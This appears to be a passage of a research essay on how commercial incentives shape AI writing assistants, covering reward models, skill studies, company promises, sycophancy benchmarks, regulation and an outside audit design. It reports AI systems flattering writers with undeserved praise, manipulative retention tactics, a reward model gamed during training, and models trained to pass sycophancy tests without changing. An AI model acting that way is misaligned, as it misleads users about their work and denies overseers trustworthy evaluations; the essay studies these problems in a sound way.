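This account is inferred from how the method works, but researchers have measured parts of it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, longer stories tended to get higher creativity ratings, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and the longer stories may simply have been better. Members of the public who judged passages for Chakrabarty and Dhillon agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. A reward model trained on such judgements could learn little beyond the few tastes the judges share, such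 as a liking for readable prose.

Scores that work well for general answers can also be poor guides to prose. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested a general-purpose reward model that gets 93% on a standard test of such models. It matched people's judgements of writing quality only 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of this proves that preference training gave assistants their style, since a model can also pick up stock phrases from the text it was first trained on.

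### Learning from edits and written criticism

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tried a reward based on expert judgement. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited, with about eight changes to each and a quality score before and after. They trained a scoring model on these to tell the edited version from the original. It matched 74.3% of the judgements in their full test, more than any other system they tried.

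One part of that test used the public's votes between chatbots' answers. The new model, which had learned editors' taste, predicted those votes with 51% accuracy, no better than chance. The votes may be noisy, since no system scored above 60% on them.

The researchers also trained a model to edit as the writers had, by finding weak phrases and rewriting them. It produced 20 edited versions of each draft, and the scoring model chose one. Nine professional writers then ranked the results, with 1 as the best. First drafts averaged 2.26, randomly chosen edits 2.09 and the scoring model's choices 1.58, so most of the improvement came from choosing well among the edits.

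A single score still leaves out the reasons for an editor's judgement. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used written criticism to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write 1,000-word stories. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique and giving a score for each story it reviewed. A smaller model learned to imitate the expert and supplied the rewards during training, and they regularly updated it with new critiques.

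When the smaller model learned only from the scores, training went wrong within 200 steps of every update, with its own scores rising while the expert's fell. Training went much better when it learned from the full critiques. The most thorough version improved the stories by 39 points out of 100, matching the level Qwen reached when Claude scored every story directly, with a third as many expert reviews.

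No person judged these stories, so the 39 points measure how far they moved towards what Claude rates highly. AI judgments of prose can differ widely from those of experts. In the test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time on one set of human and AI texts. Claude Opus 4.1 may do better, but Ye and Benton did not check its judgments against those of human editors.

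Their experiment also shows that rewards from a more expert judge don't prevent a loss of variety. Even when Claude scored every story itself, Qwen eventually began to produce a narrow range of outputs, and the researchers had to stop training before this went too far.

### One story, two revisions

Suppose a 600-word story follows Ruth, whose mother has died. She visits the lawyer, talks politely with her brother Colin, visits the lawyer again and argues with Colin over their mother's piano. Finally, she finds a letter in which her mother forgives her for leaving home. The table shows how an assistant might revise the story to appeal to most readers at a quick look, and how it might revise the same story for an editor. The story and word counts are invented.

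| Scene and original length | "Most liked" revision | Editor's revision |
|---|---|---|
| First visit to the lawyer, 120 words | 140 words: adds rain on the window and smoother transitions | 110 words: cuts a sentence explaining that Ruth feels guilty |
| Polite talk with Colin, 90 words | 110 words: states what each of them feels | 90 words: no change |
| Second visit to the lawyer, 150 words | 170 words: gives the lawyer some kind words | Cut, because only one fact in it matters |
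| Argument over the piano, 140 words | 160 words: softens Colin's insults and adds an apology | 170 words: Colin now reveals that fact, that the piano goes to whichever of them still plays |
| Ending, 100 words | 140 words: adds tears and a thought about forgiveness | 60 words: replaces the letter |
| **Total, 600 words** | **720 words** | **430 words** |

The "most liked" version might end like this:

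> Ruth read the letter through her tears, and a weight lifted from her heart. Love had been there all along.

The editor's version might end like this:

> In the piano stool Ruth found eleven receipts from the tuner, one for every year since she had left.

Readers can work out from the receipts that the mother had kept the piano ready for Ruth. The letter is easier to take in quickly because it tells them what to feel.

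The "most liked" revision keeps every scene and adds to it. GPT-4 Turbo behaved similarly in the story chains, where paraphrasing made up 44% of its contributions and elaboration another 10%. The human contributors were more likely to drop or transform parts of the plot.

Fixing a typo or a sentence that confuses Ruth with her mother would count as an improvement under both criteria. The two would also give the same result more often for a cover letter, because a busy recruiter wants something easy to follow. Readers who prefer the letter ending can reasonably enjoy it, but if the company records only which version they liked, it won't find out that the second visit to the lawyer was unnecessary.

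### Skill and ownership

An AI assistant can improve a text without improving its user's writing skills. People who worry about this most often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 54 people wrote 20-minute essays in three sessions while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions.

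After the first session, none of the ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 16 of the 18 people who had used no tools. Once people knew the question was coming, 14 ChatGPT users quoted correctly in the second session and 12 in the third, compared with 16 people without tools both times. The first result therefore probably has more to do with how closely people had attended to the text than with a lost ability to remember it.

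Kosmyna and colleagues go too far in concluding that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that such a study would need about 159 participants. They also point out that weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, and that the original paper reports one of its results on quoting in opposite directions in two places.

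Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it. They wrote about a topic they had already covered, so the session was a poor test of lasting skill. Teachers still scored their essays highly. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna also warned against reading too much into the results. The article notes that the study cannot show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think.

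A much larger set of experiments found that practising with AI can improve people's later writing without it. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, gave 2,238 people a short lesson in professional writing. Some then practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Afterwards, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI. Those who had practised with AI wrote letters that were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone, although they had put in less effort. The advantage was still there a day later.

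In a second experiment, with 2,997 people, practising with AI improved letters slightly more than feedback from professional editors. But when other people chose which applicants they would interview, the two groups did equally well. In a further experiment, reading an AI-revised letter helped as much as practising with the tool, so people seem to have learned from a good example.

These results cover a narrow skill. The researchers marked letters on five principles, such as "less is more", and had built the tool to apply the same five, so participants had seen something close to a model answer before the test. That is a reasonable way to learn to write cover letters, but we can infer little from it about whether someone who uses an assistant for a year can still plan an argument or find an ending.

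Evidence from outside writing is less encouraging. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may come from prior differences between those who did and those who didn't. An assistant probably helps people build skill most when it gives them an example to learn from, and least when it does the thinking they needed to practise.

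Writers may also care whether the text still feels like theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. In the first session of the essay study, 9 of the 18 ChatGPT users claimed full ownership of their essays, compared with 16 of those without tools. By the second session, the figures were 14 and 17.

People seem to feel more ownership of a text when they write more of it themselves. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews earlier findings that support this, and others that suggesting whole paragraphs may raise quality but reduce ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership when Writing with AI* (2025) found that people also felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they wrote longer prompts. It cites an experiment in which people felt little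 ownership of postcards that an AI had written for them, but did not name the AI as the author.

### What payment changes

Paid plans can offer a better model, room for longer documents or more attempts at a revision. The experiments described here measured how changing the model or the amount of help affected writing. None assigned people to a free or paid plan of the same product, so any effect of the plan is inferred. Comparing essays by subscribers and free users wouldn't isolate that effect either, because people who pay may write more often or care more about the result.

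*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) studied students writing in English as a foreign language. More advanced models improved the content and organisation of their work as well as the grammar and vocabulary, but could hide how well weaker students wrote on their own. If a paid plan includes a more advanced model, its subscribers will probably hand in better essays, though this is an inference from the study. The benefit shrinks if the free plan's model is already good enough for the task.

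The evidence is mixed on whether more revisions improve the writing. Professional writers clearly preferred the best of 20 edits, chosen by a scoring model trained on expert edits, to the first draft. In the all-AI story chains, where the AI just kept revising, two rounds of revision made no significant difference to creativity ratings. A subscriber who can ask for 20 versions may therefore gain little without a good way to choose between them. Producing 20 edits also costs a company roughly 20 times as much as producing one, which gives it a reason to keep such a feature for expensive plans, though this too is inferred.

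A longer context lets the model take more text into account at once, which should help a novelist who wants the assistant to check chapter 30 against chapter 2. This benefit is inferred, because the experiments used short stories, essays and letters that fit easily within any plan's limits.

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to a test of usage caps. In this pilot, 24 students wrote an essay with no AI, with at most three prompts and replies of up to 100 words, or with unlimited access. Essay quality did not differ measurably between the groups. Five of the eight students in the capped group (62.5%) would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access (25%). A gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten. The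 unlimited group also spent more time writing and produced essays more like the AI's own.

A cap meant to save money might therefore help some writers do more of the work themselves. But commercial caps are usually much looser than a limit of three short replies.

A company that charges credits by the word earns two thirds more from the 720-word version of Ruth's story than from the 430-word one. It would earn less if its assistant cut the second visit to the lawyer. If the company also trained on quick preferences, the pricing and the training could both favour longer text. This link is inferred from the price and the training method. None of these studies compared the same assistant under credits and under a flat fee.

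Credits also affect how much help people ask for. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with the logic puzzles, people asked the AI for help more often when asking cost less. Writers who pay by the word may likewise make fewer requests or ask for shorter replies, so credit pricing could make each reply longer while reducing the total AI text they use.

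## What restrains these incentives, and how could an outsider check?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in writing not to put revenue or engagement ahead of their users. Outsiders can test some of these promises by using the products. Other promises concern how the companies choose between versions of a model, and nobody can check those from the assistant's answers alone.

### What the companies have promised

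The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids the model to pursue revenue or upgrades for OpenAI or any other language model provider. No user, outside developer or system prompt can override this rule. In one example, a user on the free plan is short of money and mainly wants coding hints and help polishing emails. The model should compare the plans and explain that the free one may be enough. Telling this user they should definitely upgrade would break the rule, though the model may recommend a paid plan to someone whose needs clearly call for one.

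The rule probably protects ChatGPT's users better than it protects people who use other companies' writing tools. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can give the model their own instructions. In another of the Spec's examples, a shop's chatbot properly steers a customer towards the shop's own goods. A company selling a GPT-based proofreader could presumably have the model mention its premium plan similarly.

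The October 2025 version of the section does not mention time. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the section as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is reasonable, because a novelist who spends three hours repairing a chapter with ChatGPT may have used the time well, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which hours were beneficial. The company revised the Spec again on 18 August 2026, and its summary of the changes in *Model Release Notes* does not mention commercial goals.

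In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, so it did not promise to ignore retention. Two months later, the "Code Orange" memo included a target for daily users.

OpenAI published its advertising principles in January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It says that adverts do not influence answers, that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. It also said that during its advertising tests it would show no adverts to people it knew or predicted to be under 18, and none near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics.

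That last promise is hard to apply to writing, since a short story about a depressed father is fiction but also concerns mental health. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* doubts that a model can reliably recognise sensitive subjects among billions of personal questions, and asks how users could trust answers from a model trained to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI denies that it trains ChatGPT this way, but users have no independent evidence of that.

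*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, is the company's equivalent of the Model Spec. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, but it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can therefore write routine emails for a manager who never wants to write another one, but a student who wants to learn to write needs a different kind of help. Anthropic generally ranks honesty above helpfulness when the two conflict, so Claude should not praise a draft just because the writer wants praise.

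OpenAI points out that its Spec describes the model, not the entire product. ChatGPT breaks the Spec if it tells a writer in an answer to upgrade for no good reason. But the Spec doesn't cover an upgrade button that the app shows when the writer reaches a message cap, nor does it cover reminder emails or yearly recaps.

| Promise | What it covers | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's model does not push upgrades | Model | Yes, by asking it which plan to choose |
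| OpenAI never uses system messages to compromise objectivity intentionally | OpenAI's own products | Partly: the effect is testable, but the intention is not |
| Adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers | Product | Partly, by comparing answers with and without adverts |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | Company decisions | No, without internal records |
| Claude does not try to increase engagement or reliance | Model | Partly, by studying conversations |
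| Claude carries no adverts | Product | Yes, by using it |

### Why a promise about time leaves so much open

A company can keep a promise not to maximise the time people spend with its assistant and still choose its models by how many people return. Suppose, with invented figures, that users of version A spend 12 minutes a day with the assistant and 60% of them come back the following week, while users of version B spend 10 minutes a day and 63% come back. If the company releases B, it can truthfully say that it did not maximise time, because B's users spend less time than A's. The higher return rate could be due to better edits or to B calling dull stories compelling, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

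This is more than a theoretical possibility, since one of the methods in Chai's experiment raised retention substantially while barely lengthening conversations.

The promise to put trust before revenue is even harder to test, because both usually favour the same decisions. A version that gives better advice may also sell more subscriptions, so releasing it doesn't show which the company puts first. Cases where the company gave up something it wanted are better evidence. OpenAI did so when it withdrew the April 2025 update, which testers had returned to more often, according to employees. But it acted after a weekend of public ridicule, which was itself damaging.

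OpenAI also promised to change its training and testing after that episode. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted three months later that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### What the public tests cover

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own published test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-4o probably scored lower partly because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained that model.

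These figures are weak evidence about any single behaviour because there are, on average, fewer than three conversations for each point. If a model overpraised one draft in five, three conversations would miss the problem about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Guo and Wolfe call the results a "low-resolution view" and warn that the conversations are simple, text-only and not weighted by how often such situations arise. Since one OpenAI model grades the others, the test could also miss faults that the grader shares with them.

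In *SpecEval*, researchers at Stanford and Virginia Tech, working outside the AI companies, tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 2,360 prompts, 20 for each rule. When a model from the same company was the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. The paper gives two figures for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's rules, 79% in its introduction and 74% in its results.

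Judging a company's model with another of its models is a fair minimum standard, because the company can hardly claim that the judge is biased against it. It is a weak test for flattery, though, because a model that calls a dull story "compelling" may also rate that praise as proportionate when it grades the answer. All 16 models are also old now, so the scores are more useful for demonstrating the method than for assessing current products.

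DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to the commercial question. It tests for manipulative design with 660 prompts in six categories, including sycophancy and "user retention", which it defines as presenting the chatbot as the user's friend. Across 14 models, sycophancy was the rarest problem, at 13%. Llama 3 70B showed the retention behaviour in 97% of the relevant conversations. DarkBench doesn't measure whether users return, and an assistant could pass the retention category while ending every answer with a follow-up teaser.

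Anthropic has measured sycophancy in real conversations on a scale no outside test can match. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a figure as unflattering as 38%. Its classifier assessed, among other things, whether praise was proportionate to merit, so the company could presumably also run it on feedback about drafts.

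Published tests can also leave out parts of the product that subscribers encounter. In its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says it evaluates the base model without system-level safeguards. That is a sensible way to study a model, but subscribers use it with a system prompt, memory and usage caps.

### Which laws reach a writing assistant?

Several laws and proposals touch the features that this kind of product uses to keep and charge people. None sets a limit on praise.

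| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Does it reach a writing assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | Has applied since February 2025 | Yes, but only where significant harm occurs or is likely |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned, not law | Probably, depending on the final text |
| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | In force since January 2026 | Arguably general chatbots, but probably not proofreaders |
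| US "click to cancel" rule | Struck down in July 2025 | It would have covered paid plans; older laws still do |
| Senator Markey's bill on chatbot adverts to minors | Proposed | Only assistants that carry adverts |

The EU's ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that encouraged a person in a mental health crisis might meet that standard, but one that persuaded a novelist to send out a weak manuscript almost certainly would not, even if all its praise was false.

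The Digital Fairness Act could fit these products better, because the European Commission intends it to deal with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and subscription traps. Streaks and follow-up teasers might count as addictive design, and a hard-to-find cancellation page might count as a subscription trap. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text before companies have any duties under it.

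California's law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A spelling checker is clearly outside the law. ChatGPT is more plausibly covered, even when someone uses it only to fix a cover letter, because it remembers its users and some of them call it a friend. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

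An earlier draft of the California bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their products from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement, the part most relevant to engagement design, before the bill passed. The resulting law deals mainly with disclosure and protecting vulnerable users.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's "click to cancel" rule would have made cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down days before it was due to take full effect because the agency had skipped a required step in making it. Companies must still follow a 2010 federal law that requires clear terms, consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges, and states such as California have stricter rules.

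Easy cancellation makes retention a better measure of whether subscribers want the product, since fewer of them stay only because cancelling is tedious. It could also give a company more reason to flatter users, because the company then has to make them want to stay, and praise is one way to do that.

Senator Edward Markey's bill would restrict the adverts that chatbots show to minors. OpenAI says it already keeps adverts away from people it knows or predicts to be under 18, so for ChatGPT the bill might mainly turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty. The bill wouldn't affect a writing tool funded by subscriptions.

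A law against excess praise would be hard to write, because even the experienced teachers in the SyPr study often disagreed about what was excessive. Regulators would probably do better to require companies to test for it and publish the results.

### Remedies and what they would cost

Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) lists measures that companies could adopt, but says they are unlikely to do so unprompted because some of the measures may conflict with how they make money. The costs are real and vary considerably between measures.

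A company could ask writers what they think of the advice after a few months, once an editor or recruiter has had time to respond to the draft. If 5% of people answer, it would have to contact 10,000 users to get 250 answers about each of two versions. Reaching that many users is easy for OpenAI with ChatGPT but difficult for the maker of a small writing app. People who answer may also differ from those who don't, and some will still have had no outside feedback.

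The larger drawback of a three-month survey is the time it takes. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and by November subscribers were using GPT-6.2. The results would often be about a model that the company was about to replace. The survey might be more useful for finding out which quick measures predict lasting satisfaction. If thumbs-up clicks predict it badly for fiction, the company can give them less weight when it trains the next model on feedback about stories.

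OpenAI now lists sycophancy among its evaluations, but a test restrains the company only if a bad result can stop a release. Georgetown Law also recommends that companies publish the results before they release a model.

Such a test needs many drafts, or it will block good models by chance. Suppose the company blocks any model that overpraises more than 15% of drafts, and a new model's true rate is 12%. The model would fail about one time in seven if tested on 100 drafts, but less than one time in 100 if tested on 1,000. Product managers may resist the rule because each false alarm could delay improvements in other abilities.

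Engineers could also train a model to pass a familiar test without making it franker in general. Williams and colleagues found that published sycophancy tests often missed the harmful behaviour their training had produced. The company would need to keep some drafts secret and replace them regularly. It should also count how often the model unfairly criticises good drafts. Otherwise, the easiest way to pass would be to praise nothing.

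Georgetown Law recommends separating revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety, and ensuring that executives' pay does not reward sycophantic design that raises retention. But this separation loses useful information. People sometimes cancel because an assistant is vague or preachy, and those who decide how it behaves ought to know that.

Separating the behaviour team also does little if the team has no authority. OpenAI released the April 2025 update although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was uneasy about it. A stronger arrangement would let the behaviour team see why people cancel, but give it the power to reject a version regardless of the A/B test results.

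Letting users choose the tone is the easiest remedy, and ChatGPT already offers a choice of personalities. This helps writers who want blunt feedback but does less for the many who prefer an agreeable reader.

OpenAI's Model Spec lets the model adapt its tone to hints in the conversation, but requires an explicit request from the user before the model departs from truthfulness or objectivity. For the dull short story, a warm personality could begin with what works and a blunt one with the slow middle, but both should point out the slow middle. A company could check this by submitting the same draft under every personality and comparing the faults identified in each answer. This would take little effort and would show whether the setting changes only how the advice is delivered.

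### An audit that outsiders could run

An outside group could test whether the plan a writer uses affects how much undeserved praise they get. It would collect 250 drafts from writers who agree to take part, covering stories, essays and cover letters of varied quality. Editors would rate each draft before any assistant saw it. The auditors would then submit every draft, with the same neutral request, in three ways:

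- through the free plan of the consumer app
- through the paid plan
- directly to the same model, without the consumer system prompt

The auditors should start a new conversation for every draft, with memory turned off, since an earlier exchange could change the answer. They should submit each draft by all three routes on the same day and in random order, in case the company changes something during the study. Graders who don't know which answer came from which plan would then decide whether the praise was excessive. They could use the SyPr measure if human readers checked a good share of its decisions.

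The number 250 comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of drafts in each group. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the plans don't differ, the audit will wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. Suppose the true rates of excess praise are 15% and 25%:

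n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01 ≈ 247

About 250 drafts per group are therefore enough to distinguish 15% from 25%. Distinguishing 15% from 20% would take about 900 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

The formula treats the groups as separate sets of drafts. Submitting the same drafts to each plan can reduce the number needed, because a draft that gets excess praise on one plan will often get it on the other. Suppose 13% of drafts get excess praise only on the free plan, 3% only on the paid plan and 12% on both. The rates are still 25% and 15%, but a test that compares the answers draft by draft needs only about 125 drafts.

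Comparing three groups with one another takes three tests, which raises the risk of a false positive. Correcting for this increases the number of drafts needed per group from 250 to about 330. Grading errors matter even more. If graders catch 80% of excessive praise and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable praise, true rates of 15% and 25% will look like 20.5% and 27.5%. The auditors would then need about 580 drafts per group for a single comparison. Collecting five answers to each of 50 drafts gives less information than collecting one answer to each of 250, because answers to the same draft tend to be similar.

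The table shows how to read some possible results, assuming that both plans use the same model.

| Free plan | Paid plan | Model without system prompt | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 15% | Something specific to the free plan, such as its instructions |
| 25% | 25% | 15% | Something in the consumer app, such as its system prompt |
| 15% | 15% | 25% | The app reduces praise that the model would otherwise give |
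| 25% | 25% | 25% | No sign that the app or plan matters; the praise probably comes from training |

If the two plans use different models, the auditors also need to test each model directly, which adds a fourth group. Otherwise they could mistake a weaker model's poor judgement for a commercial decision. They also need to confirm that the version they test directly is the one in the app, which may require the company's help. The small experiment on follow-up teasers had no group that used ChatGPT's actual system prompt. Auditors could partly fill that gap for Claude by adding Anthropic's published prompt to the bare model and checking whether its rate of praise then matches the app's.

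OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT's free plan opt out of adverts in return for fewer messages a day, which allows another comparison. Auditors could randomly assign new free accounts to keep the adverts or turn them off, then submit the same drafts from both groups. If the answers differed in how much they praised the drafts or how readily they recommended products, that would cast doubt on OpenAI's promise that adverts do not influence answers. Finding no difference would support the promise for those drafts, but would not show whether advertising had influenced the training of the model that both groups use.

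The exercise is affordable: it needs 750 answers, in three groups of 250, and the main expense would be paying editors to read the drafts. Caps on free plans would slow it, and a company's terms may restrict automated use, so the auditors might recruit volunteers to submit the drafts by hand. They should also record whether each answer identifies the draft's main fault, suggests an upgrade or ends with a teaser, since this adds little work.

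Outsiders can audit an assistant's answers to find which subscription plan, app or model gives excess praise, but they need the company's internal records to explain why. The most revealing records would cover choices between two candidate models, where one brought more people back and the other gave more accurate feedback. A list of which model the company released each time would test its promises better than checking the assistant's feedback on any number of drafts.
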